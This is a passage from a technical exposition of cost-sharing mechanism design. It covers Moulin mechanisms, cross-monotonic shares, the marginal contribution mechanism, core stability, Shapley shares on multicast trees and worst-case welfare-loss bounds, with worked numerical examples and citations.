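The same procedure can fail if the scheme is not cross-monotonic. In the earlier example of the player who lives far away, an equal split raises player 1's share from 3 to 4.5 when player 2 joins. Suppose also that serving player 2 alone costs 8.

Suppose both players value the service at 4. Both decline the price of 4.5, so nobody gets the service. If player 1 reports 5 instead, only player 2 declines, and player 1's price falls to 3. Player 1 gains 1 by lying alone, so the mechanism is not even strategy-proof. The outcome now also depends on the order of removal. If the mechanism removed only player 2 in the first round, player 1 would get the service by telling the truth. If it removed player 1 first, player 2 would face a price of 8 and decline.

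In the proof's notation, S is empty, and S′ and U both contain only player 1. Player 1 would accept the share of 3 in U but dropped out when the price was 4.5. Step 4 uses cross-monotonicity to rule this out.

Step 1 can also fail. Suppose player 1 values the service at 5 and player 2 values it at exactly 4.5. Both get the service and each pays 4.5. If player 2 reports 0 instead, player 1 pays only 3 and player 2's net gain is still zero. Here U contains both players, and player 1 pays more in U than after the lie.

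The costs in this example are submodular, so the planner can fix both problems by switching to incremental shares, which are 3 for player 1 and 6 for player 2 when both take part. If both players value the service at 4, player 2 declines to pay 6, and player 1 gets the service for 3 without having to lie.

For some schemes, no other way of choosing the served set would stop coalitions from gaining by lying. Pountourakis and Vidali construct one for four players. Nearly all the shares are 30, but player 1 pays 20 when exactly players 1, 2 and 3 are served, and player 2 pays 20 when exactly players 1, 2 and 4 are. Suppose that players 1 and 2 have values high enough to guarantee them the service, and that players 3 and 4 have values of exactly 30. Players 1 and 2 never both pay 20, so whichever set the mechanism chooses, at least one of them pays 30. If it is player 1, then player 4 can refuse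 the service while player 3 reports a value high enough to guarantee it. Player 1 then pays 20, and players 3 and 4 still have net gains of zero. If it is player 2, players 3 and 4 can swap roles.

Cross-monotonicity is sufficient to prevent this but not always necessary, and Pountourakis and Vidali identify a weaker condition that is both.

### The marginal contribution mechanism

Moulin and Shenker compare these mechanisms with one that always serves the efficient set. Let w(N) be the greatest surplus that any set of players can achieve according to the reports, and let w(N − i) be the greatest surplus without player i. The *marginal contribution mechanism* serves the efficient set (the largest one if there is a tie) and charges each member

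x_i = v_i − [w(N) − w(N − i)],

where v_i is player i's report. The player's net gain is the term in brackets, which is the amount that the player adds to the surplus.

Player i's payment equals the cost of the served set, minus the reports of its other members, plus w(N − i). Player i's net gain is therefore the surplus of the served set, counting i at their true value, minus w(N − i). Player i cannot affect w(N − i), and the mechanism maximises the surplus according to the reports, so telling the truth maximises i's net gain.

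Moulin and Shenker also proved that, under the standing requirements, this is essentially the only efficient strategy-proof mechanism. In any such mechanism, player i's net gain must equal w(N) minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. If i's value is zero, i pays nothing and adds nothing to the surplus, so the net gain is zero and w(N) equals w(N − i). The amount must therefore be w(N − i). Efficient strategy-proof mechanisms can differ only in whether they serve indifferent players. By contrast, every cross-monotonic scheme has a Moulin mechanism, and for submodular costs these are essentially the only group-strategy-proof mechanisms that collect the exact cost.

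The marginal contribution mechanism may collect very little. Schoppmann gives the example of a service that costs 1 however many people use it, with two players who each value it at 1. The greatest surplus is 1 with both players and 0 with either alone, so each player's contribution is 1 and each pays nothing. A Moulin mechanism with equal shares charges them 1/2 each.

Coalitions can also manipulate it easily, as the running example with true values 4, 1.2 and 1.2 showed. The table compares the effect of the same lie, in which players 2 and 3 both report 4, under this mechanism and the Moulin mechanism. Moulin and Shenker call the party that covers any deficit the *banker*.

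| Mechanism | Reports | Players served | Price | Net gain of player 1 | Net gain of players 2 and 3 | Banker's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4, 1.2, 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 each | 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 each | 3 |
| Moulin, equal shares | 4, 1.2, 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 each | 0 |
| Moulin, equal shares | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | −0.8 each | 0 |

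When everyone tells the truth, the two mechanisms give the same result. The Moulin mechanism has no banker to exploit, so when players 2 and 3 lie, they each pay 2 for a service they value at 1.2. Player 1 gains 1 from their lie, which is not enough to compensate them for their combined loss of 1.6.

Some lies against the marginal contribution mechanism require no coordination. In another of Moulin and Shenker's examples, serving either of two players costs 6 and serving both costs 8. Each player's value is 5. If both tell the truth, they get the service and pay 3 each, which leaves a deficit of 2. If player 1 reports 7 instead, player 1 still pays 3, but player 2's price falls to 2 and the deficit grows to 3. Moulin and Shenker show that, in general, players who already get the service can raise their reports without changing their own price, and that this never hurts the other players and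 sometimes helps them. A Moulin mechanism with equal shares would charge each player 4 whether player 1 reported 5 or 7.

### Recovering only part of the cost

The proof of group-strategy-proofness doesn't require the shares to add up to the cost, so it also works for cross-monotonic schemes that recover only a fraction α of the cost. The mechanism then recovers at least that fraction whatever the players report. Jain and Vazirani (2001), in *Applications of approximation algorithms to cooperative games*, used this for networks whose costs are not submodular, with shares that always recover at least half of the cost.

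Shared trucks are another case where this helps, because the cost jumps whenever a group needs one more truck. Zhang and colleagues tested thousands of shipment combinations and found that for most of them, no cross-monotonic scheme can recover the full cost. They therefore divide a smoothed cost that never exceeds the actual one. Under certain conditions, their mechanism recovers at least half of the shipping cost, and a government or trade association would have to cover the rest.

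A subsidy of this kind can lead the mechanism to serve too many players. In the taxi example, serving one or two players costs 1 and serving three costs 2. A player alone is charged 1, and two or three players are charged 1/2 each. If each player's value is 0.6, all three accept 1/2. The service is then worth 1.8 to them in total but costs 2, whereas serving only two of them would have been worth 1.2 and cost 1. The players still have no reason to lie, but their shares don't cover the full cost, so their acceptance no longer shows that the service is worth providing.

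## What the core guarantee covers and what it leaves out

When the Moulin mechanism uses budget-balanced shares, no group of served customers pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. Young (1980), in *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises*, explains that if some of a regulated monopoly's customers pay more in total than the cost of serving them alone, a rival firm can offer them lower prices and still make a profit.

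The core guarantee covers only the players who get the service. Players whom the mechanism leaves out can sometimes do better by making their own deal, either with each other or with players who already get the service.

### The outcome as a strong equilibrium

The outcome is also stable in the game where players decide whether to request the service at the shares set by ξ. This game can have several equilibria, as in the example with three values of 2.2, where nobody requests the service in one of them.

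A *strong equilibrium* is an outcome in which no group can jointly change its requests so that at least one member gains and none loses. That equilibrium is not strong, because all three players could request the service together and pay 2 each. Moulin and Shenker showed that the mechanism's outcome is always a strong equilibrium and that each player's net gain is the same in every strong equilibrium.

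The proof that the outcome is a strong equilibrium resembles the one for lying coalitions. Suppose a group changes its requests and nobody in it loses. Any newcomers to the served set belong to the group, so they accept their shares. By cross-monotonicity, they and the originally served players would all accept their shares if served together. But the mechanism already serves the largest set whose members all accept, so there are no newcomers. Without newcomers, nobody's share falls and nobody in the group gains.

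This argument can fail when players make the service more expensive for each other, for example through congestion. Suppose serving one player costs 1, serving two costs 3, and each player values the service at 1.2. With equal shares, either player would pay 1 to be served alone, but neither would pay 1.5 to be served with the other. There are two equilibria, each serving a different player, and each player prefers the one in which they are served. According to Moulin and Shenker, when added costs rise in this way, a formula always leads to a unique strong equilibrium essentially only if it charges players their added costs in a fixed order. In this example, player 1 would pay 1 and player 2 would pay 2 if both were served.

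If the players' values are 1.2 and 2.5, both accept those shares, and the outcome is a strong equilibrium. But it is not in the core, because serving player 2 alone would cost only 1. In a strong equilibrium, no group can gain by jointly changing its requests, but a group may still gain by leaving and buying the service separately, which the core rules out. Cross-monotonic, budget-balanced shares prevent both kinds of gain.

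### A deal that the mechanism misses

An *excludable public good* costs the same however many people use it, and the provider can exclude anyone who does not pay. Suppose such a good costs 1, two players value it at 0.9 and 0.4, and the mechanism uses equal shares. Each player is first offered a price of 0.5, and player 2 declines. Player 1 then faces the full price of 1 and also declines.

Nobody gets the good, although it is worth 1.3 to the two players together. If player 1 paid 0.7 and player 2 paid 0.3, they would cover the cost and gain 0.2 and 0.1. The mechanism's outcome still satisfies the core conditions because the served set is empty, so it has no members who could leave.

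The outcome is also a strong equilibrium. If both players requested the good at 0.5 each, player 1 would gain 0.4 but player 2 would lose 0.1. The definition does not allow player 1 to compensate player 2. If it did, player 1 could transfer 0.2 to player 2, and they would pay 0.7 and 0.3 respectively.

To account for such deals, let w(T) be the greatest surplus that the members of a group T can achieve on their own, whether or not the mechanism serves them. An outcome is in the *surplus core* if the total net gain of the set N of all players equals w(N) and every group T has a total net gain of at least w(T). In the example, w is 0 for each player alone and 0.3 for both together, so the surplus core consists of every split of the cost of 1 in which player 1 pays between 0.6 and 0.9.

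A group T made up only of served players gains at least w(T), the most it could gain by leaving, because its members together pay no more than it would cost to serve only that group. Any group that could do better by leaving must therefore include someone the mechanism did not serve.

Such a group can also include served players. Suppose serving one, two or three players costs 3, 5 or 6, split equally among those served, and players 1, 2 and 3 value the service at 4, 2.2 and 1.2. The mechanism serves only player 1, who pays 3. Players 1 and 2 could buy the service together for 5, with player 1 paying 2.9 and player 2 paying 2.1. Each would be better off by 0.1 than under the mechanism.

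When costs are submodular, the mechanism's outcome is in the surplus core exactly when the served set is efficient. Efficiency is necessary because the net gains must add up to the greatest possible surplus. It is also sufficient. Suppose the served set S is efficient and some served players consider leaving with some unserved ones. The unserved players together value the service at no more than they would add to the cost of S, since otherwise serving them would raise the surplus. By submodularity, they would add at least as much to the cost of serving only the served players who leave, so including them brings those players no benefit. The served players cannot gain by leaving without them either.

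### Why the mechanism cannot always reach the surplus core

A mechanism that always reached the surplus core would serve an efficient set and collect exactly its cost. No strategy-proof mechanism can do this for all possible values, so the gap is not specific to equal shares or the Moulin mechanism. It exists even though stable outcomes are available, since the surplus core is never empty when costs are submodular.

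Players can reach the surplus core if the planner gives up strategy-proofness. In Young's mechanism, each player bids a price, and a regulator serves the set whose bids exceed its cost by the most. The players in that set pay their bids, and everyone can revise their bids over several rounds. Young proved that a strong equilibrium exists for any cost function if the regulator breaks ties suitably, and that every strong equilibrium serves an efficient set. His definition of a strong equilibrium is slightly weaker and only rules out changes from which every member of a group gains. When costs are submodular, the strong equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in the surplus core.

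In the example, bids of 0.7 and 0.3 are a strong equilibrium if the regulator provides the good when the bids just cover its cost. But neither player has a bid that is best whatever the other does. Player 2's best bid is 0.1 if player 1 bids 0.9, and 0.4 if player 1 bids 0.6. If both bid their true values, they pay 1.3 for a good that costs 1.

Young also reports an experiment with six players, using cost data from a Swedish public enterprise. The players knew only their own values, not the cost function, yet within 10 rounds their bids came within about 0.3% of a core solution. This is encouraging, but it is one test with a small group. A later paper on the mechanism, *Cost Allocation, Demand Revelation, and Core Implementation*, proposes using it to set access charges for public facilities and regulated monopolies.

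If costs are not submodular, the surplus core can be empty, and Young's mechanism may then collect more than the cost. In one of Young's examples, six towns value a water supply at 18, 18, 15, 14, 12 and 8. Supplying four towns costs 30 and supplying five costs 40. In equilibrium, the first five towns pay 10 each, for a total of 50, which is 10 more than the cost. If one of them bid less, the regulator would drop it, because serving only the other four would still yield a surplus of 10.

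Planners who want both strategy-proofness and exact cost recovery have to accept that some worthwhile deals will not happen, and players may find it hard to make those deals on their own. In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.4, no single price covers the cost of the good. At 0.4 both players buy it and pay 0.8 in total, and at any higher price only player 1 does, paying at most 0.9. The players would have to pay different prices, and each has a reason to understate their value when negotiating them. Served players who consider leaving by themselves do not have this problem, since they only need to compare their shares with the publicly known cost.

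In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) measure the distance from the core in a setting without money. In one of their examples, several research groups share a telescope that can operate only in some periods. Each group receives a budget of credits, and in every period a mechanism such as Moulin's decides who gets the data and how many credits they pay. The core condition is that no coalition could make every member better off using only its portion of the operating periods.

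The core guarantee is that, in one equilibrium, no coalition could give every member more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times what they already receive, where n is the number of players. This holds with high probability and up to an error that vanishes as the number of periods grows. The factor is 1.5 for two players and about 2.9 for ten. It comes from the most surplus the mechanism can lose in a single period, so the guarantee is weaker when the mechanism can lose more.

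### When the shares cover only part of the cost

For some cost functions, cross-monotonic shares can recover only a fraction α of the total cost. The planner can then either find an outsider to pay the rest or raise the shares.

The first option preserves the limits on what each group pays. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2018) apply it in *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* to services for which finding the cheapest solution is computationally hard, so the mechanism may build a more expensive one. The shares must then recover a fraction of what the mechanism spends without exceeding the cost of the cheapest solution.

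The core conditions do not protect the outsider. In the taxi example, three players who each value the ride at 0.6 pay 1/2 each for two taxis that cost 1 each, and the outsider pays the remaining 1/2. A player who stayed home would lose only 0.1 and save the outsider 1/2, so the outsider would be better off paying a player to stay home.

The second option is to multiply all the shares by 1/α. The shares then always cover the cost and remain cross-monotonic, so the mechanism is still group-strategy-proof. But a group T may have to pay up to C(T)/α. In the taxi example, α is 3/4, so each of three players pays 2/3 instead of 1/2. Any two of them pay 4/3 in total and could save 1/3 by sharing their own taxi. The provider also makes a profit when only one or two players travel.

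To avoid that profit, the planner could raise the shares only for groups that don't cover their cost. The payments would then equal the cost, but each player's share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when a third player joined, so the shares would no longer be cross-monotonic. Suppose the values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. If everyone is truthful, players 1 and 3 decline the first price of 2/3, player 2 then declines the price of 1, and nobody travels. If player 1 reports 0.7 instead, only player 3 declines. Players 1 and 2 then pay 1/2 each, and player 1 gains 0.1 by lying without colluding with anyone.

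| Taxi shares | One player | Two players | Three players | Outsider's payment for three | Can players gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider pays the rest | 1 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 | No, unless they pay each other |
| All shares multiplied by 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 each | 2/3 each | 0 | No, unless they pay each other |
| Only the shares for three raised | 1 | 1/2 each | 2/3 each | 0 | Yes, even alone |

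For any single group with an empty core, the smallest subsidy and the smallest overcharge are two measures of the same gap. In *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023) collect several such measures and show how to convert between them. For three taxi passengers, an outsider must contribute at least 1/2. Without that contribution, the passengers can cover the full cost only if some group pays at least 4/3 of the cost of serving that group alone. No group would want to leave if each member had to pay an extra 1/6 to do so.

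The factor 1/α is a worst case, and a group may have no reason to leave even when its members pay more than the total cost. If serving one, two or three players costs 3, 5 or 6 respectively, three players could pay 2.5 each, or 7.5 in total, and no smaller group could save by leaving. Zou and colleagues suggest using this kind of calculation to find the highest tax a planner could add without driving anyone away.

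### Leaving compared with lying

Players can try to get a better deal by leaving the mechanism or by misreporting their values within it. The table shows which of these a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares prevents.

| What players might do | Shares equal the cost | Outsider pays the rest | All shares multiplied by 1/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served players leave and buy the service themselves | Prevented | Prevented | Possible, saving up to a fraction 1 − α of their payments |
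| A group that includes unserved players buys the service | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Players lie together without paying each other | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Players lie together and pay each other | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Lies that involve side payments can be harmless. If two players value the good at 0.9 and 0.4 and each share is 0.5, player 2 could report 0.5 and player 1 could pay player 2 0.2. Both would get the good, and their final payments would be 0.7 and 0.3, as if they had bought it on their own.

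The marginal contribution mechanism always serves the efficient set, but its charges may not cover the cost. With submodular costs, no group T can gain by leaving, even if it includes unserved players, because its net gain is at least w(T), the most it could gain on its own. In the example, the mechanism charges the players 0.6 and 0.1, and the banker pays the remaining 0.3. If both players report 1, they get the good for free and the banker pays the entire cost.

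## Submodular costs, the Shapley value and lost welfare

When costs are submodular, the planner can choose among many cross-monotonic schemes that collect exactly the cost. Every such scheme sometimes turns away players whom it would be efficient to serve, and the schemes differ in how much welfare they can lose this way.

### Shapley shares on a tree

The standard example of a submodular cost is the cost of a *multicast tree*. A source broadcasts through a fixed network without loops, and each link carries one copy of the signal no matter how many players beyond it are listening. Each link has a fixed cost, and C(S) is the total cost of the links on the paths from the source to the members of S.

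Suppose a trunk link costing 6 runs from the source to a junction. From the junction, a link costing 1 leads to player 1 and a link costing 4 leads to player 2. Another link, costing 3, runs from player 2's location to player 3. Serving all three players costs 14.

As with the airlines' runway, the Shapley value splits the cost of each link equally among its users, because each of them is equally likely to be the first to need it:

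| Link | Cost | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source to junction | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Junction to player 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction to player 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 to player 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The *Shapley mechanism* is the Moulin mechanism that offers these shares. Suppose the players value the broadcast at 5, 3.5 and 9. Player 2 declines the first price of 4. Players 1 and 3 must now split the cost of the trunk, and player 3 must cover the full cost of the link costing 4, so their prices rise to 4 and 10. Player 3 declines, which raises player 1's price to 7, and player 1 declines too. Nobody gets the broadcast, although it is worth a total of 17.5 to the three players and serving them all costs 14.

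In a large network, the computers along the tree may have to work out the shares by exchanging messages. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker, in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, showed that the marginal contribution mechanism needs only two messages per link. They also gave evidence that the total number of messages for the Shapley mechanism grows quadratically.

### The scheme with the smallest worst-case loss

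The *welfare loss* is the greatest surplus that any served set could achieve minus the surplus that the mechanism achieves. It is 3.5 in the example, but it can be larger if the players drop out one at a time, each with a value just below the price they face at that point. If they drop out in the order 1, 2, 3, the prices under the Shapley mechanism are 3, 5 and 13. Nobody is served, so the mechanism's surplus is zero. The values total almost 21 and serving all three players would cost 14, so the loss is almost 7.

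The table shows the sum of these prices for every order, under both the Shapley value and incremental shares. Under incremental shares, player 1 joins first and pays 7, then player 2 pays 4 and player 3 pays 3.

| Order of dropping out | Shapley value | Incremental shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 5 + 13 = 21 | 7 + 10 + 13 = 30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 + 8 + 10 = 21 | 7 + 3 + 10 = 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 + 4 + 13 = 21 | 4 + 7 + 13 = 24 |
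| 2, 3, 1 | 4 + 10 + 7 = 21 | 4 + 7 + 7 = 18 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 + 4 + 10 = 21 | 3 + 7 + 10 = 20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 |
| Average | 21 | 21 |

The worst case is the largest sum minus 14, which is 7 for the Shapley value and 16 for incremental shares.

Both columns have the same average, as would the column for any other budget-balanced scheme. If players leave in a random order, every group of a given size is equally likely to remain at some point, and each of its members is equally likely to leave next. When the remaining group is S, the next player to leave therefore faces an average price of C(S)/|S|, however the scheme divides C(S). The largest sum cannot be below the average, so no budget-balanced scheme can have a smaller largest sum than one that gives the same sum for every order.

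On a tree, the Shapley value does this because a link with cost c and p users adds c/p + c/(p − 1) + … + c to the sum, whatever the order. Moulin and Shenker prove the general case with a result of Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. They conclude that for any submodular cost, the Shapley value has a smaller worst-case welfare loss than every other budget-balanced cross-monotonic scheme. With n players in the set N, that loss is

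Σ_{S ⊆ N, S ≠ ∅} [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · C(S) − C(N).

The sum is the average over all orders of the players. On the tree, the three single players contribute (7 + 10 + 13)/3 = 10, the pairs (11 + 14 + 13)/6 = 6⅓ and the full group 14/3 = 4⅔. These add up to 21, and subtracting the full group's cost of 14 gives a loss of 7.

The proof must also show that no other values can cause a larger loss. Let A be the set that the mechanism serves and T the largest efficient set.

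1. T contains A. If some members of A were outside T, adding them to T would not lower the surplus, because they accept shares that cover at least the cost they would add.
2. If any group of players from T \ A joined A, at least one of them would decline, or the mechanism would have served the whole group. We can therefore remove the players in T \ A from T one at a time so that each one's value is below their share at that moment.
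3. Now extend this order so that the players outside T leave before them and the members of A leave last. Shares never fall as players leave, so the players outside T leave at prices that add up to at least C(N) − C(T), and the members of A leave at prices that add up to at least C(A).
4. The prices for the whole order therefore add up to at least C(N) − C(T) + v(T \ A) + C(A), where v(T \ A) is the total value of the players in T \ A. This equals C(N) plus the welfare loss, so the loss is at most the sum for some order minus C(N).

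Moulin and Shenker prove by induction on the number of players that only the Shapley value achieves the minimum. If every order gives the same sum, a player's share must equal the sum for the whole group minus the sum for the group without that player, which determines all the shares.

The theorem ranks schemes only by their worst case. When the values are 5, 3.5 and 9, shares of 4.5, 3 and 6.5 would have served everyone. These shares are in the core, so they belong to some cross-monotonic scheme, but the planner would have to choose that scheme without knowing the values.

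### A good worth twice its cost that nobody gets

The Shapley mechanism loses the most welfare, relative to the cost, when the service is an excludable public good. Suppose the good costs 1 and four players value it at 0.99, 0.49, 0.33 and 0.24, just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The Shapley shares split the cost equally among the players served.

| Round | Players remaining | Price | Who declines |
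|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | Player 4, whose value is 0.24 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | Player 3, whose value is 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | Player 2, whose value is 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Player 1, whose value is 0.99 |

Nobody gets the good, although it is worth 2.05 to the players together and costs 1. As the values approach 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the loss approaches 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08 times the cost. With n players it approaches 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 1.93 for 10 players and 6.5 for 1,000. This limiting loss grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

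Incremental shares do much worse. The first player in the order pays the full cost of 1, and the others pay nothing. If all four values are just under 1, the first player declines, the next player becomes first and declines too, and so on until no one is served. The loss is almost 3, whereas everyone would have accepted an equal share of 1/4.

Moulin and Shenker compare this loss with the largest deficit of the marginal contribution mechanism, which serves the efficient set but leaves a banker to pay part of the cost. That deficit never exceeds the total cost. For an excludable public good that costs 1, the deficit can equal the full cost, so the largest welfare loss under the Shapley mechanism is smaller than the largest deficit with two or three players and larger with four or more. In the tree example, the largest deficit is 10 and the largest welfare loss is 7. These are different kinds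 of quantity, because the players keep what the banker pays, whereas nobody receives the lost welfare.

### Why the loss needs a different yardstick

Joan Feigenbaum and three co-authors proved in 2003 that no strategy-proof mechanism that recovers a fixed fraction of the cost can also guarantee a fixed fraction of the greatest possible surplus. Roughgarden and Sundararajan explain that, for every such mechanism, there are values at which a positive surplus is possible but the mechanism serves nobody.

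The difficulty already arises with two players and a public good that costs 1. Suppose a strategy-proof mechanism achieves a positive surplus whenever one is possible. If player 2's value is 0.8, the mechanism must serve both players whenever player 1's value is between 0.2 and 1, because serving only one would cost more than that player's value. Player 1's price is therefore at most 0.2. By the same reasoning, player 2's price is at most 0.2 when player 1's value is 0.8. So if both values are 0.8, the mechanism collects at most 0.4. If both are 0.99, it collects at most 0.02. A mechanism that always recovers at least a tenth of the cost must therefore sometimes achieve no surplus when a positive surplus is possible.

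Roughgarden and Sundararajan turned to the *social cost*, which is the cost of the served set plus the values of the players left out:

π(S) = C(S) + Σ_{i∉S} v_i.

Social cost equals the total value of all players minus the surplus, so the set with the lowest social cost also has the greatest surplus. But the two measures give different ratios. If two players value the good at 0.9 and 0.4, serving nobody achieves none of the possible surplus of 0.3. Its social cost is 1.3, compared with 1 for serving both, a ratio of 1.3. In the example with four players, the ratio of social costs approaches 25/12, or about 2.08.

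Roughgarden and Sundararajan argue that the constant added in this yardstick must be at least the total value of the efficient set, or no guarantee is possible. This is their reply to the objection that a large enough constant makes any ratio look better. They also state their results without ratios, as a bound of the form ρ·C(S*) on the welfare loss, where S* is an efficient set.

This bound does guarantee a fraction of the surplus when the service is worth much more than it costs. If the greatest possible surplus is at least η times C(S*), the mechanism achieves at least a fraction 1 − ρ/η of that surplus. With four players, ρ is about 1.08 for the Shapley mechanism. If the players in the efficient set S* together value the service at five times its cost, η is 4 and the mechanism achieves at least about 73% of the greatest possible surplus.

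### Summability

Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that a single number determines ρ for any Moulin mechanism that covers its cost. A scheme ξ is *α-summable* if, for every set S and every order i_1, …, i_k of its members,

ξ(i_1, {i_1}) + ξ(i_2, {i_1, i_2}) + … + ξ(i_k, S) ≤ α·C(S).

The players join one at a time, and we add up the share each one faces on arrival. These are the same sums as in the table of orders, with players joining instead of leaving. On the tree, the Shapley value is 1.5-summable (21/14), and incremental shares are only about 2.14-summable (30/14).

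If a cross-monotonic scheme covers the cost and is α-summable, the welfare loss of its Moulin mechanism is at most (α − 1)·C(S*), and its social cost is at most α times the minimum. The proof starts from the social cost of the served set A and turns it into a bound that depends only on S*, without ever lowering the total:

1. Replace C(A) with the shares of A's members, which cover it.
2. For each served player outside S*, replace the share with the player's value, which is at least as high.
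3. For the served players in S*, use the shares they would face when joining one at a time. These are at least as high, by cross-monotonicity.
4. Add back the players in S* whom the mechanism dropped, starting with the last one dropped, and replace each one's value with their share on joining. Each of them declined a price above their value, and the share is at least that price because fewer players are present.

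The total now consists of the values of the players outside S* and the shares of the members of S* as they join. By summability, these shares add up to at most α·C(S*).

If every share is positive, the bound is exact. If we give players values just below their shares in the worst order, everyone drops out and the loss comes as close to (α − 1)·C(S*) as we like. If some shares are zero, the loss can be smaller than the bound, because a player who pays nothing never drops out and so some orders cannot occur. The theorem does not require submodular costs, and Roughgarden and Sundararajan apply it to networks in which the planner chooses the routes, where the worst-case loss grows faster.

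For the Shapley mechanism with submodular costs, the sum is the same for every order, so it equals the average over random orders. When the j-th player joins, the j players present pay C(S_j) in total, where S_j is the set of players present. The newcomer is equally likely to be any of them, so their expected share is the average of C(S_j)/j, which is at most C(S)/j. If S has k members, adding these up gives at most

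(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)·C(S) = H_k·C(S),

where H_k is the k-th *harmonic number*. The welfare loss is therefore at most (H_k − 1)·C(S*), where k is the number of players in the efficient set. This can be far fewer than all the players.

For an excludable public good that costs 1, no Moulin mechanism that covers the cost has a smaller worst-case welfare loss than the Shapley value's H_n − 1. When all n players remain, at least one faces a share of 1/n or more, and that player drops out if their value is just below the share. At least one of the other n − 1 players then faces a share of 1/(n − 1) or more, and their value can be set the same way. Repeating this until everyone has dropped out gives values that sum to at least H_n, less an arbitrarily small amount. Serving all the players would have cost only 1, so the welfare loss is at least H_n − 1, up to that small amount.

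The loss is smaller when costs grow with the number of players. For example, if the cost of serving a group is the square root of its size, the Shapley mechanism's welfare loss is at most about C(S*), regardless of the size of S*.

### Can any strategy-proof mechanism do better?

Moulin mechanisms are group-strategy-proof, and a planner who requires only strategy-proofness has more mechanisms to choose from. Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018) studied this larger class for an excludable public good in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* Among deterministic strategy-proof mechanisms that collect exactly the cost and treat players with equal reports equally, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case welfare loss. Without equal treatment, the worst-case loss still grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of players, even if the mechanism uses randomness and recovers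 only a constant fraction of the cost.

An example with random values shows why the logarithm is unavoidable. Suppose the good costs 1 and the values of n players are drawn independently, each with probability 1/(2nx) of being at least x for any x between 1/(2n) and 1. A player who faces a price p in this range pays p · 1/(2np) = 1/(2n) on average, and no price outside the range raises more. In a strategy-proof mechanism, a player's price does not depend on their own value, so the n players together pay at most 1/2 on average. A mechanism that covers its cost must therefore serve nobody at least half the time.

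But the players' values add up to (ln 2n + 1)/2 on average, which is about 4.3 for 1,000 players. The variance of this total is below 1 for any n, so the total is rarely much below its average. So for some values, the mechanism serves nobody even though the players together value the good at roughly (ln n)/2.

Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, allowed a mechanism to collect more than the cost. They proved that equal sharing still has the smallest worst-case welfare loss with two players, but they constructed mechanisms that do better with three or more. These mechanisms sometimes serve a player and exclude another who values the good more. They can also drop a player after everyone's value has risen or stayed the same. Equal sharing is optimal again if the planner rules out either outcome.

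The planner can also reduce the loss by collecting less than the cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan divide the Shapley shares by √H_n, so the mechanism recovers at least a fraction 1/√H_n of the cost. Its social cost is then at most 2√H_n − 1 times the minimum. With 30 players, H_n is about 4, so the mechanism recovers at least half of the cost, and the bound on social cost falls from 4 times the minimum to 3 times. Lower shares keep more players in the mechanism, including some whose values do not justify the cost. For this reason, no Moulin mechanism can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than √(log k), however little it collects.

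### When the planner knows which values are likely

The worst case matters less to a planner who has a good idea of what people will pay. *Mechanism design for public projects via three machine learning based approaches* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a public good whose players have values drawn independently from a known distribution, which the planner can use to choose the shares. The mechanism remains strategy-proof even if the planner is wrong about the distribution, because strategy-proofness only requires the shares to be cross-monotonic.

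Equal sharing is often the best choice here too. With two players, it maximises the expected number of players served if the distribution's density is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm is concave, as it is for uniform and normal distributions. With three players, the same result holds if the density also never increases. Under a further condition on the density, equal sharing maximises the expected surplus as well. An earlier version of the work, *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (2020), proves that equal sharing is optimal for four players with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. For larger groups, Guo and colleagues calculated upper bounds on what any mechanism could achieve, and equal sharing came close to them for uniform and normal values.

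For other distributions, equal sharing can be far from optimal. Suppose the good costs 1 and each of two players values it at either 0.25 or 0.9, with equal probability. If each pays 0.5, they get the good only when both value it at 0.9, which happens a quarter of the time. If player 1 instead pays 0.8 and player 2 pays 0.2, both get the good whenever player 1's value is 0.9, which happens half the time. The expected surplus rises from 0.2 to about 0.24. With more players, the number of possible groups makes such shares hard to find by hand, so Guo and colleagues train neural networks to look for them.

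In a large group, the planner needs very little information to do well. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, showed that a simple fixed fee then comes close to the best possible mechanism, and that truth-telling is each player's best strategy. For instance, suppose a good costs 100 and 1,000 players have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fee of about 0.113 covers the cost, and about 113 players decline to pay it. Excluding them loses about 6 of a possible surplus of 400, while the harmonic bound allows for a loss of almost 650.

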